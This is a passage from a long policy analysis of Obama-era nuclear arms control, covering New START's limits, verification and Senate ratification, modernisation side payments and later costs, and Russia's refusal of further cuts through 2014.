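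This goodwill had some practical effect. In the third week Iran tried to keep deadlocked committees working, which might have left the conference without a final document. Egypt's delegation talked the non-aligned states out of supporting Iran, and Egypt and Brazil later pressed Tehran to accept the text. Sagan and Müller doubted that this would have happened without the change in American policy. But disarmament alone was not enough, because Egypt also required the United States to support a conference, planned for 2012, on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

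Sagan's clearest case is Indonesia, one of the states whose ratification the CTBT needs. Its foreign minister cited New START and the posture review when he announced in May 2010 that Indonesia would begin ratifying the CTBT. Its parliament approved the treaty in December 2011. Sagan also pointed to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 46 exporting states agreed in June 2011 to stricter conditions for selling enrichment technology. That example is weaker because the group had been discussing such rules before Obama took office.

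The record among nuclear powers was mixed. Britain adopted a similar policy in October 2010. Russia's military doctrine of February 2010 allowed a nuclear response to conventional attack only if the existence of the state was threatened. A few months earlier, officials had suggested that the doctrine might allow such a response even in local wars. The doctrine came out two months before the American review, so any American influence on it must have come from the Prague speech and the treaty talks. Sagan found little or no direct effect on France, China, India or Pakistan.

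Goodwill also faded quickly when a measure required sacrifices. On 9 June 2010, less than two weeks after the NPT conference, the Security Council voted on new sanctions against Iran. Russia and China voted in favour, and Sagan connects Russia's vote with Obama's policies. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated their own nuclear fuel deal with Tehran, voted against. Neither Brazil nor Egypt had accepted the Additional Protocol.

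Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, denies that there is a significant link between the size of the American arsenal and proliferation. In an earlier version that he gave the House Armed Services Committee, he examined states without nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2000. Across all states, the likelihood of exploring, pursuing or acquiring the bomb did not change with the size of the American arsenal, after allowing for factors such as wealth, industry and hostile neighbours. He also found no general relationship between arsenal size and 375 votes on 25 Security Council resolutions about proliferation, or between arsenal size and the passing of sensitive nuclear technology to other states. Two of his additional tests pointed the other way. American allies were more likely to explore a bomb of their own while the United States was cutting its arsenal, and after 1968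 states were less likely to pass on sensitive technology when that arsenal was larger.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that removing a thousand American warheads makes Iran or North Korea less interested in having nuclear weapons. They are a weaker test of the administration's theory, because the number of warheads is a poor measure of commitment to abolition. The United States made its largest cuts when abolition was not its policy. Council votes are also an imperfect measure, since sponsors often weaken a resolution until it can pass, and the vote doesn't show how much cooperation they failed to get. Kroenig accepted that his measures might miss subtler effects on diplomacy, but he questioned how much a friendlier reception for American diplomats mattered if it did not change who got the bomb.

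Knopf (2012) compared the arguments on both sides in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* and expected signs of commitment to disarmament to increase support for non-proliferation overall. His explanation, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, is mainly about fairness. People who think the other side has broken a bargain may refuse to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them. States without nuclear weapons therefore pay less attention to warhead numbers than to policies that show whether a nuclear power intends to keep its weapons indefinitely. American ratification of the CTBT would be an especially strong sign of commitment. Knopf expected the effect to be modest, because governments have many other reasons for their nuclear policies.

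In 2009 and 2010, Obama's policy seems to have improved nuclear diplomacy and helped bring about a few specific decisions, but there is no good evidence that it stopped a nuclear weapons programme. Even the diplomatic gains depended on further progress. Sagan told the House Armed Services Committee that many governments were waiting for more treaties and for American ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty before they would do more themselves. Some nuclear powers were waiting for stricter controls on everyone else before they disarmed further.

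### Critics who wanted more and critics who wanted less

Supporters of disarmament mostly welcomed the new policy but complained about its limits. John Isaacs of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said in the Ploughshares Fund's *Obama narrows the role of nuclear weapons* that the posture review's positives significantly outweighed its negatives, but he regretted that it lacked both a sole-purpose declaration and a no-first-use pledge. The Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR* called the review transitional rather than transformational and found some of its qualifications unnecessary. These were apparently included partly because of a possible attack by North Korea. If the world's strongest conventional military still needed the option of using nuclear weapons first, weaker states could claim to need it more.

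Conservatives objected to the goal itself. In the *Wall Street Journal* on 30 June 2009, Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, and Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, questioned whether a world without nuclear weapons would be peaceful or secure, and warned that the American deterrent was decaying. Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute sceptically called the administration's theory about other governments the "credibility thesis", a term the New Paradigms Forum applied to the posture review. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, complained in April 2010 that the new assurance appeared to let the International Atomic Energy Agency decide which states American nuclear weapons could deter. He was mistaken. Gary Samore, Obama's arms control coordinator, said that the United States would judge compliance for itself.

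A more serious objection concerned allies. Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state under George W. Bush, told the House Armed Services Committee in 2012 that America's most powerful tool against proliferation was its nuclear arsenal, because it allowed rich and technically advanced allies to do without their own. Kori Schake of the Hoover Institution thought that cutting to 300 deployed weapons, a number then under discussion, could tempt other states to match the United States. Knopf's research on security guarantees suggests that the danger is smaller when more weapons remain. He found that allies tend to judge a guarantee more by the quality of their relations with Washington and how closely it consults them than by the size of its arsenal.

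The conservative critics had more influence over what happened next. Ratifying New START required 67 votes in the Senate, so Obama needed Republican support. When Republicans asked for money to modernise the arsenal, they could hold him to his promise in Prague to keep it effective.

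## New START and what its approval in the Senate cost, 2010–2011

New START was the only pledge from the Prague speech that became a binding limit on nuclear weapons. Obama and Medvedev signed it in April 2010, four months after the 1991 START treaty expired, ending American and Russian inspections of each other's bases. The new treaty restored inspections but reduced the two arsenals only slightly. To get it through the Senate, Obama promised large sums for the remaining weapons, which left him with much less to offer Republicans in return for supporting the CTBT.

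### What the treaty limited

The *New START Treaty* covered only long-range weapons. It gave each side seven years to get below three ceilings.

| Ceiling | What counted | What did not count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 deployed warheads | Every warhead on a deployed missile, and one for each deployed heavy bomber | Warheads in storage and all short-range weapons |
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Missiles in their launchers, and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons | Spare missiles, and bombers converted to conventional use |
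| 800 launchers, deployed or not | Silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and heavy bombers | Launchers that a side had disabled |

The gap between 700 and 800 allowed for empty launchers, such as the tubes of a submarine under repair. Each government could divide its forces among missiles and bombers as it liked, and Article V allowed both to modernise and replace their weapons. The treaty ran for ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five. Either could leave with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

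Like earlier treaties, New START did not require anyone to destroy warheads, and a government could comply by putting them in storage. Its elimination rules covered launchers and bombers and were looser than START's. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes several reductions that required very little of the United States. 100 US missile silos had stood empty for years but still counted under START because nobody had blown them up or dug them out. The Air Force could now remove them from the count by filling them with gravel. B-1 bombers that no longer carried nuclear weapons and four submarines that had switched to conventional missiles also dropped out of the count.

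### Sixty bombers, sixty warheads

The treaty counted the actual number of warheads on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many weapons it could carry. Sixty bombers able to carry ten weapons each therefore counted as 60 warheads, leaving 540 weapons uncounted. A country with those bombers could also put 1,490 warheads on its missiles. It would then declare 1,550 warheads but have 2,090 weapons ready for its long-range forces. That total is not far below the 2,200 allowed by the 2002 treaty.

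Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists applied the rule to the forces of March 2010. He estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, of which about 1,650 would count, and that Russia had about 2,600, of which about 1,740 would count. On these estimates, the United States was 100 warheads above the new ceiling and Russia was 190 above it. The White House advertised a 30% cut from the 2002 treaty, but that figure described the reduction in the limit, and neither country had to cut its weapons by that much to comply.

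American officials told Kristensen's organisation that they had wanted to count real bomber weapons, but that Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. The Congressional Research Service gives a more technical reason. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an inspector looking at the aircraft would always count zero, and the negotiators had to pick some number. The two explanations are compatible, since inspectors without access to the bunkers had nothing to count. But the negotiators could have picked a higher number, as START had attributed ten warheads to each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

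The ceilings also left the United States with more room than Russia to add warheads to its existing missiles. Russian missiles already carried close to their full load, while many American missiles had empty spaces, and the United States had thousands of warheads in storage to fill them.

### How each side checked the other

Kristensen thought New START was mainly a treaty about verification and confidence. He urged both countries to ratify it quickly so they could negotiate deeper cuts. Under the treaty, each side declared in a shared database how many missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads it had and where the weapons were, and it updated the totals every six months. The 2002 treaty had required a warhead total only once, on its last day. Each missile had its own identifier, usually a serial number, and each side had to notify the other when it moved a missile. If a satellite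 or an inspector found a missile away from its listed location, that was a violation. Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

Each side could then carry out 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival, the inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile at the base was carrying, then picked one missile and checked that its number was right. The other eight inspections covered weapons that were not deployed, and launchers and bombers that a side said it had converted or eliminated.

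Even a sample of ten missiles a year is likely to expose cheating over time. Suppose a government secretly put extra warheads on one missile in twenty. One random check would have a 5% chance of finding one, ten checks in a year about a 40% chance, and a hundred checks over ten years more than a 99% chance. A government that wanted a meaningful advantage would have to cheat on many missiles, which would make it easier to catch. The inspections could not detect a hidden reserve, however, because nobody counted the warheads in storage.

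### What Kyl wanted

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. In late 2010 the Senate had 56 Democrats and two independents who voted with them, so with every senator present, New START needed nine Republican votes. Most people in Washington assumed that Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, would decide whether it got them. He had led the campaign that defeated the CTBT in 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*, he made it clear early on that the administration would have to convince him it was spending enough on the weapons complex, the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads.

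Others had made this demand before Kyl. In October 2008 Robert Gates, secretary of defense under George W. Bush and later Obama, said there was "absolutely no way" to keep a credible deterrent and shrink the stockpile without either nuclear testing or modernisation. A memo that the U.S. Department of State (2015) later released quotes the remark. Congress had also passed a law requiring the president to submit a plan for the arsenal along with any new treaty. Obama submitted the plan on 13 May 2010. It proposed $80 billion over ten years for the weapons complex, an increase of about $10 billion, and "well over $100 billion" for missiles, submarines and bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that many senators had made such a plan a condition of their support.

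Republicans had other objections. The treaty's preamble recognised a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and Kyl and others feared that Russia would use this wording against American missile defence. The treaty's only binding limit on missile defence barred each side from putting interceptors in launchers built for long-range missiles, or the reverse, which the United States had no plans to do. Mike Enzi of Wyoming, whose state has a missile base, complained that Russia would keep a ten-to-one advantage in short-range weapons and that only the United States would have to make reductions.

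Enzi had a point about the launchers. Kristensen expected Russia to fall to around 400 missiles and bombers by 2017 as old ones wore out, so a ceiling of 700 would hardly constrain it. Some critics concluded that the United States was making concessions for cuts Russia would make anyway. But without a treaty there would be no inspectors to confirm the cuts, and American military leaders thought inspections were important enough to support the treaty openly.

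### From the midterm elections to the vote

By August the Senate had held more than 20 hearings and briefings, and the administration had answered nearly 1,000 written questions. According to Brookings, most doubts about the treaty itself seemed settled by then, and the debate had shifted to money. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty on 16 September.

On 2 November the Republicans won control of the House of Representatives and gained six seats in the Senate. One of the six new senators took his seat at once, and the other five were to follow in January. After that, the treaty would need 14 Republican votes instead of nine, and the committee would have to approve it again, so delaying the vote had become a way to defeat the treaty.

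Kyl announced on 16 November that he did not think the Senate could finish work on the treaty before the new Congress met. Administration officials had just flown out to see him, and one of them later called his announcement one of the lowest moments of their time in government. The next day the White House published a larger budget for the weapons complex, totaling more than $85 billion (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2010), but Kyl did not change his mind.

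Obama chose to look for Republicans who would vote against their leaders rather than wait for a less friendly Senate. On 18 November he appeared before reporters with Henry Kissinger, James Baker and other Republican veterans and said that every month without a treaty was a month without inspections in Russia. Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* (2010) describes how Obama telephoned senators himself while Hillary Clinton and John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, collected endorsements. James Schlesinger, who had once ridiculed Reagan's talk of abolition, also endorsed the treaty. The Council for a Livable World's *New Start Treaty* (2010) describes his support as important because he had opposed earlier arms control treaties.

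Opponents tried to delay the treaty until the Senate ran out of time. Kyl said working on it in December showed disrespect for Christmas. Jim DeMint of South Carolina threatened to have the whole text read aloud, which would have taken more than a day, but his party's leaders dropped the idea. On 15 December the Senate voted 66 to 32 to start debate, with nine Republicans in favour.

Republicans then proposed amendments to the treaty, including one from John McCain to delete the sentence in the preamble about defensive weapons. The treaty's supporters voted them all down, because any change to the text would have meant reopening negotiations with Russia. But they accepted four Republican-backed amendments, two of them from Kyl, to the Senate's own resolution of approval, which could bind the president without involving Russia.

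Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, said on 20 December that he opposed the treaty. The next morning Gates repeated his support, and Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, the third-ranking Republican, said he would vote for it. Several others followed within hours. That evening the Senate voted 67 to 28 to end debate.

The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Three Republicans were absent, so the required two-thirds majority was 65 of the 97 senators voting, and the treaty passed with six votes to spare. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) gives the margin as four, which would be right if all 100 senators had voted. All 58 Democrats and independents voted in favour, so the treaty needed seven Republican votes. It received 13 from the 39 Republicans present.

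Eight years earlier the Senate had approved George W. Bush's treaty with Russia by 95 votes to none. "70 votes is yesterday's 95," Kerry told reporters. If Obama had waited until January, he would have been one vote short in a full Senate even with the same 13 Republicans, and some of them were retiring. The institute argues that voting after the election gave moderate Republicans the political cover they needed. That seems likely, but the treaty also passed because the outgoing Senate was still sitting.

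Russia's parliament approved New START in January 2011, and the treaty took effect on 5 February. Both sides met its limits by the 2018 deadline.

### What the administration gave in return

To win opponents' consent to New START, Obama made several side payments, which are concessions on other matters. The resolution that the Senate adopted, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), made most of them conditions binding on the president. It had fourteen conditions, up from ten in the committee's autumn version, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*.

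| Subject | What the administration promised |
|---|---|
| Weapons complex | About $85 billion over fiscal years 2011–2020 |
| Delivery systems | Over $100 billion over the same ten years, and a certified intention to modernise or replace the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines |
| Two new plants, one for uranium in Tennessee and one for plutonium work in New Mexico | Faster design, then a request for full funding; estimated cost $7.9–12.3 billion together |
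| Missile defence | A letter of assurance from Obama, and formal notice to Russia that American defences would keep improving, including every phase of the system planned for Europe |
| Short-range weapons | An attempt to open talks with Russia within a year |

The $85 billion that Solash reported as additional funding in *U.S. Senate Ratifies 'New Start' Nuclear Treaty With Russia* was the whole planned budget for the nuclear weapons complex from 2011 to 2020. The White House's yearly figures rise from $7.0 billion in 2011 to between $9.4 and $9.8 billion in 2020, and total between $85.4 and $86.2 billion. Ten years at the 2010 level of $6.4 billion would have totaled $64 billion, so the planned growth was roughly $22 billion before inflation. The part added during the treaty fight was smaller still, at about $10 billion in May and $4 to 5 billion in November. Roughly a quarter of the November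 money appears to have gone to pensions for contractors' staff, which had little to do with nuclear strategy.

Reif (2013), in *Fact Sheet*, confirms that the administration's two totals both cover fiscal years 2011 to 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Plan Shows Cuts and Massive Investments* gave more than $100 billion as the cost of new delivery systems from 2010 to 2030, which is half the yearly rate of the administration's $100 billion. The administration's figure included the upkeep of existing weapons as well as their replacements. Published prices for new systems accounted for only about $32 billion of it, nearly all for submarines.

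These concessions may not have won the votes. Kyl and McCain each got amendments into the resolution and then voted against the treaty. But Johnny Isakson of Georgia, who voted for it, said in the Congressional Record that the amendments had dealt with the two contentious points, missile defence and modernisation. Both senators from Tennessee, where the uranium plant was to go, also voted yes, and one of them, Bob Corker, mentioned everything that had been done as a result of the treaty when he announced his support. So the concessions failed to win over Kyl, for whom they were mainly meant, but probably helped with others, who could tell their voters that they had got something.

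The promise of ten years of funding caused trouble later, because the president could promise to request the money but not that later Congresses would approve it. The administration had said in its *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010) that the figures were projections, not "fixed in stone". The Senate nonetheless treated them as a minimum in its resolution. If Congress provided less, the president had 60 days to report on how he would make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. By 2013 both the budget requests and the money Congress approved had fallen below the plan, and Reif describes how Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee tried to block funds to carry out New START in response.

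### Why the test ban never reached a vote

Gary Samore, Obama's arms control coordinator, still had the Prague pledge to ratify the CTBT on his agenda the day before the Senate approved New START. But the administration never asked the Senate to vote on the test ban.

The most obvious reason the White House didn't seek a Senate vote on the CTBT was a lack of Republican support. From January 2011 the treaty would have needed 14 Republican votes, and only 13 Republicans had voted for New START, a modest treaty that every living Republican former secretary of state supported. A second defeat, after the one in 1999, might well have hurt the test ban more than no vote at all. Brookings expected the White House to wait until it saw a chance of winning, and that chance never came.

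Obama also had less left to offer Republicans in talks about the CTBT. Many people in Washington had expected the modernisation money to be the administration's best offer in those talks, but the administration had already used it to bargain for New START. Nikolai Sokov and Miles Pomper of the Monterey Institute made this point in an essay that Inside Defense excerpted on the day of the vote.

In one respect, the spending strengthened the case for a test ban. Opponents had long argued that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads to know that they still worked. The administration had raised the budget for inspecting warheads from $158 million to $239 million a year, and it reported that laboratory science was keeping the stockpile reliable better than expected. Monitoring of other countries' tests had also improved since 1999. These were good answers to technical objections,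 but they offered sceptical senators no new benefits for their states.

Delay also did much less harm with the CTBT than with New START. When New START was before the Senate, inspections in Russia had already stopped, and Obama could point to what the United States was losing each month. But the United States had not tested since 1992 and would continue to refrain from testing whether or not the Senate voted on the CTBT. U.S. ratification would not have brought the CTBT into force either, because other countries had also not ratified it. The benefit depended mostly on how other governments would respond, the kind of indirect effect that Brown and Deutch had doubted in 2007.

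### The bill since 2010

Obama's plan covered the ten years to 2020, before most of the new weapons were due. The Congressional Budget Office must publish an estimate of the cost of nuclear forces every two years. The latest is *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025).

| Estimate published | Years covered | Ten-year cost of nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2015–2024 | $348 billion |
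| 2017 | 2017–2026 | $400 billion |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | $494 billion |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | $634 billion |
| 2023 | 2023–2032 | $756 billion |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | $946 billion |

The $946 billion includes $357 billion to operate and maintain the forces and $460 billion to modernise them, their factories and the systems that warn of attack and transmit orders. The other $129 billion is an allowance for overruns, based on how much such programmes have exceeded their budgets. The allowance may be too low because the estimate leaves out a large recent increase in the cost of Sentinel, the new land-based missile.

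These totals are not directly comparable with the roughly $185 billion of 2010, because they cover later years and more kinds of equipment, and inflation has reduced the value of the dollar. Each new estimate also drops two cheap early years and adds two expensive later ones, which accounts for about a third of the latest rise. Roughly half of the rise comes from higher budgets for years that the previous estimate already covered. The figures for the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons complex, are more comparable. Its share for 2025–2034 is $245 billion before overruns, nearly three times the $85 billion Obama promised, though the newer figure also includes work on submarine reactors.

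The costs have kept rising since. Liang (2026) reports in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* that President Trump asked for $71.4 billion for nuclear weapons in the Pentagon's 2027 budget alone, 15% more than a year earlier. The Navy's estimate for building twelve new submarines had risen by $20 billion in two years, to $146.4 billion.

### Whether the treaty bought the buildup

In *New START Ratification*, written during the Senate fight, Kristensen accused a handful of senators of using the treaty to extort billions for their favourite projects. In *The Ratification Premium*, the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue more generally that a president with a dovish reputation can get an arms control treaty approved, but has to concede more than a hawk would, usually by spending more on defence in areas the treaty does not cover. Obama, who had made abolition his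 policy, made large concessions for a treaty that did not abolish nuclear weapons. Bush had conceded much less in 2002 for a treaty without inspections. The comparison offers some support for their argument, though the Senate had also become more partisan in the meantime.

The timing only partly supports this reading. The White House raised its offer in May, when it sent the treaty to the Senate, and again the day after Kyl refused to support it. But Obama had asked for nearly 10% more for the weapons complex in February 2010, before the treaty existed, and in Prague he had promised to keep an effective arsenal.

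Much of the equipment was also getting old. In its November update, the administration expected the existing submarines to start retiring in 2027 and planned to keep the land-based missiles and air-launched cruise missiles in service only until about 2030. Work on a new submarine had begun in fiscal year 2010. A smaller arsenal would not have saved much on the factories, because the officials in charge of the weapons complex said that even a much smaller stockpile would need nearly the same buildings and skills.

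An old missile can, however, be retired without a successor. The Congressional Budget Office's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* reports the Pentagon's position that the country must refurbish or replace essentially everything "that it decides to retain". The decision in 2010 was therefore partly about whether to keep land-based missiles, submarines and bombers for another generation, and the Senate made Obama certify that he intended to keep all three. Later presidents were not bound to agree, but any who wanted to drop one would have had to explain why they were breaking the bargain behind the treaty.

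There is little sign that Obama wanted to drop a leg of the nuclear triad. The Pentagon was already planning to keep bombers indefinitely and studying a new land-based missile. Most of the growth in cost came after 2015, under several presidents, and some of it came from unexpected overruns. Getting the treaty approved probably added around $15 billion for the weapons complex and strengthened the commitment to replace the whole triad. It does not explain most of the $946 billion, and a Senate that had rejected New START would probably not have spent less on nuclear weapons.

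The bargain also had a diplomatic downside. Sokov and Pomper warned that so large an investment might make other states question whether the United States was sincere about disarmament. In Prague, Obama had told those governments that the United States would take steps to show it was serious about abolition. The first step they saw was a limit of 1,550 warheads, accompanied by a promise to rebuild the forces carrying them.

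## Why no second round of cuts followed, 2011–2016

New START took effect in February 2011, and Obama wanted a second treaty to follow it. When he signed New START, he had called for further talks with Russia on stored and short-range warheads, so the next agreement might have covered every nuclear weapon the two countries had. Roberts (2019), in *On Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament*, counts this among the administration's "stretch goals", which looked ambitious but not implausible in 2009. Roberts, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear policy until 2013, reports that the two governments never discussed the second step.

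### The offer in Berlin

Before proposing further cuts to Russia, Obama needed to know how many nuclear weapons the United States could do without. The Pentagon began a study in the summer of 2011 and expected to finish it in 90 days. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, writes in Brookings' *How U.S.-Russia Relations Complicate Obama’s Nuclear Arms Legacy* that the completion date kept slipping. In 2012 the White House put the study and any new proposals on hold to avoid a fight over nuclear weapons during an election campaign.

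Obama announced the result at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 19 June 2013 (White House, *President Obama Speaks to the People of Berlin*, 2013). He said the United States could protect itself and its allies with up to a third fewer deployed strategic warheads, and that he intended to seek negotiated cuts with Russia. A one-third cut from New START's limit of 1,550 would have left about 1,030. He also promised to work with NATO towards "bold reductions" in American and Russian short-range weapons in Europe, but gave no figures.

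At the last data exchange, in March 2013, the United States had 1,654 deployed strategic warheads and Russia had 1,480. To reach 1,030, the United States would have had to remove about 620 and Russia about 450. They could presumably have put the removed warheads in storage, as they could under New START.

According to Pifer, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted that the lower number was enough for deterrence and American war plans. So in principle, the United States could have made the cut alone. But Roberts explains that the administration wanted a force "second-to-none", partly to reassure allies, so Obama made the reduction depend on Russia.

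Russian officials started rejecting the offer the same day. *Russia and President Obama's disarmament initiative* (2013), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, collects their replies. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, found it unacceptable that the United States was developing missile defences while wanting Russia to give up offensive weapons. Yuri Ushakov, an aide to President Vladimir Putin, said that other nuclear-armed states had to be included. The next day the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep talking only if the talks also covered missile defence and precision conventional weapons.

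### Why missile defence matters more when arsenals are small

George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 because he wanted protection against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Obama planned interceptor sites in Romania and Poland with Iran in mind, but Russian officials had no guarantee that later, faster interceptors could not stop Russian missiles. After the withdrawal, no treaty limited how many interceptors the United States could build.

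Suppose the United States has 50 interceptors and each one stops one warhead. They would make little difference if Russia launched its whole force at once, but they could make a large difference after an American first strike, because fewer Russian warheads would be left to stop.

| | Russia has 1,500 warheads | Russia has 1,000 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Survive a first strike that destroys 90% | 150 | 100 |
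| Of these, get past the interceptors | 100 | 50 |
| Survive a first strike that destroys 95% | 75 | 50 |
| Of these, get past the interceptors | 25 | 0 |

With the number of American interceptors unchanged, cutting Russia's arsenal by a third would halve the number of warheads that get through in retaliation if an American first strike destroys 90% of the arsenal, and reduce it to zero if the strike destroys 95%. A Russian planner could therefore tolerate American defences at 1,500 warheads and object to them at 1,000. Gorbachev had faced the same problem at Reykjavik.

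The example is too favourable to the attacker, because Russia kept many missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find, and real interceptors often miss. In 2013 the United States had 30 interceptors to protect its own territory from long-range missiles and planned to add 14. It would probably have fired several at each warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that Russian experts saw no current or near-future American system that would have "any significant impact" on Russia's deterrent. But a new treaty might last ten years or more, and nobody could tell the Russians what defences the United States would have by the end of it.

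A limit on interceptors would have addressed this worry, but Obama could not offer one. When the Senate approved New START, it required him to tell Russia that American missile defences would keep improving. Republican senators refused even to discuss such limits, according to Perkovich's *Nuclear Zero After Crimea* (2014).

The administration tried smaller concessions. In 2010 NATO and Medvedev agreed to explore a shared missile defence, but in May 2011 both governments backed away from a tentative understanding their negotiators had reached. In March 2013 the Pentagon cancelled the last phase of the European system, which was meant to include interceptors able to stop intercontinental missiles. A month later American officials proposed an agreement to share information about missile defences. Brookings' *Moscow Should Stop Stonewalling on Arms Cuts* argues that this would have given the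 Russian military plenty of time to react if the defences grew. The Russians dismissed the proposal, which would have shown them how many interceptors the United States had but would not have stopped it from building more.

### Conventional weapons, short-range weapons and other nuclear powers

A first strike can be carried out with conventional weapons. The United States was planning Prompt Global Strike, a system that would quickly hit a target anywhere in the world with a precise conventional weapon. On 12 December 2013, Putin warned the Russian parliament that such weapons, combined with missile defence, "may bring to naught all earlier agreements" on strategic arms (Interfax, *Putin*, 2013). Pfeifer (2013) thought Putin had Prompt Global Strike in mind.

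Russia was particularly exposed to this danger because it had fewer missiles. In March 2013 it had 492 deployed missiles and bombers, while the United States had 792. To get past American defences, Russia was also introducing new missiles that carried at least three or four warheads each, but an attacker who destroyed one of these missiles on the ground would destroy several warheads.

The United States wanted to negotiate over short-range weapons, of which Russia had far more. By 2013 the United States had about 180 nuclear bombs in Europe, and Kimball (2013), in *How to Break the Deadlock on Missile Defense*, saw no military need for them. When the Senate approved New START, it required Obama to seek talks on short-range weapons, so a second treaty that left them out would have been hard to ratify.

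Russia's short-range nuclear weapons helped make up for its weak conventional forces. Lavrov wanted any further cuts to take account of NATO's advantage in conventional forces, according to The Moscow Times (2013). That advantage would matter more if Russia gave up its short-range weapons. Russian officials didn't mention these weapons when they replied to the Berlin speech.

The two sides could conceivably have traded reductions, because the United States had its own surplus that worried the Russians. It had thousands of warheads in storage and could put many of them back on its missiles. A single limit on all warheads would have forced each side to reduce the weapons the other feared. But inspectors would then have had to count stored warheads, which Russia had reportedly resisted during the New START talks.

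Lavrov's remaining objection was that further cuts would bring Russia and the United States down to levels "comparable to the nuclear arsenals" of other countries. At 1,030 warheads, each would still have had more than three times as many as France, the next largest nuclear power, which had about 300. The objection was more plausible if Russia counted its potential enemies together. OSW reports that Russian officials wanted Britain's submarine missiles, which are American-made, included in the American total.

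Arms control between two rivals often runs into a third-party problem, because it is hard for them to limit themselves while a state outside the agreement is free to build up. Russia wanted other nuclear powers in the talks before it cut further. Obama also wanted them to join eventually, and his administration sought regular high-level talks with China about nuclear forces, but Roberts says these were only occasional and took place largely without the Chinese military. China, as Hu had said in 2009, expected the states with the largest arsenals to cut first.

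Some American experts thought the Russian conditions were excuses. Brookings called the demand to include other nuclear-armed countries in the talks a new pretext, raised after the United States had cancelled the part of its European missile defences that Russia disliked most. But by Pifer's own later account, Russian officials were already raising other countries' nuclear forces by mid-2011, along with missile defence and conventional weapons.

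OSW concluded that Russia did not want deeper cuts in any case. Equality with the United States gave it a status no other country had, and it hoped to use the prospect of talks to stop the interceptor sites in Romania and Poland. Roberts puts more weight on Putin's strategy of using nuclear danger to make Western governments cautious. He recalls that when he asked, in effect, for measures to build confidence and security in Europe, a Russian participant in unofficial talks replied that the Americans already had too much of both.

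The list of conditions was so long that the Russian government probably had little interest in an agreement. But the United States never offered a binding limit on missile defence, Russia's most consistent request, so it is impossible to know what Russia would have given in return.

### Whether the stall began before Crimea

Nuclear cuts had stalled well before Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, so the seizure does not explain why they stalled. Pifer dates Russia's loss of interest to mid-2011, when Medvedev was still president. Putin, then prime minister, returned to the presidency on 7 May 2012. That September, Reif wrote in *Prague, Revisited* (2012) that Russian resistance, Republican obstruction and the American election had together blocked the next steps.

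Russia refused Obama's Berlin offer in June 2013. It then granted asylum to Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets, and a week later, on 7 August, Obama cancelled a summit with Putin planned for September. The White House cited both the asylum decision and the lack of progress on nuclear cuts and missile defence. The two countries' foreign and defence ministers met two days later, but nothing from their meeting suggested that the summit would have achieved much, according to Brookings' *U.S.-Russian Arms Control in the Absence of a Summit*.

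The earlier record shows that Russia was refusing to negotiate further reductions before it seized Crimea. In January 2017 Vice President Joe Biden said that Russia had refused "for the past three years", which would put the start of the refusal at about the time of the annexation on 18 March 2014. Reif (2014), in *Obama's nuclear legacy on the line*, had already judged that everything on the president's nuclear agenda except Iran had stalled. He published this on 27 February, the day armed men took over Crimea's parliament.

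The annexation of Crimea did rule out unilateral American cuts like those both Presidents Bush had made, because new cuts would have looked like a reward for aggression. Doyle (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons*, says the invasion made it politically impossible to cut unilaterally or even to declare reduced reliance on nuclear weapons. But Obama had already had five years to make such cuts, and Pifer blames the administration's timidity as well as Russia and the Republicans.

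The Ukraine crisis hurt the prospects for new arms control agreements more than it hurt existing ones. By February 2014, the United States and Russia had carried out more than 100 inspections under New START and exchanged almost 6,000 notifications (Pifer 2014, *New START at Three … and What Next?*), and both continued to implement the treaty after Russia annexed Crimea. Each benefited from the inspections whether or not it trusted the other, whereas a new treaty would have required further concessions and another Senate vote.

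### The violation of the INF Treaty

At the end of July 2014 the US State Department announced that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a cruise missile. The 1987 treaty, which followed the Reykjavik summit, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations of its own.

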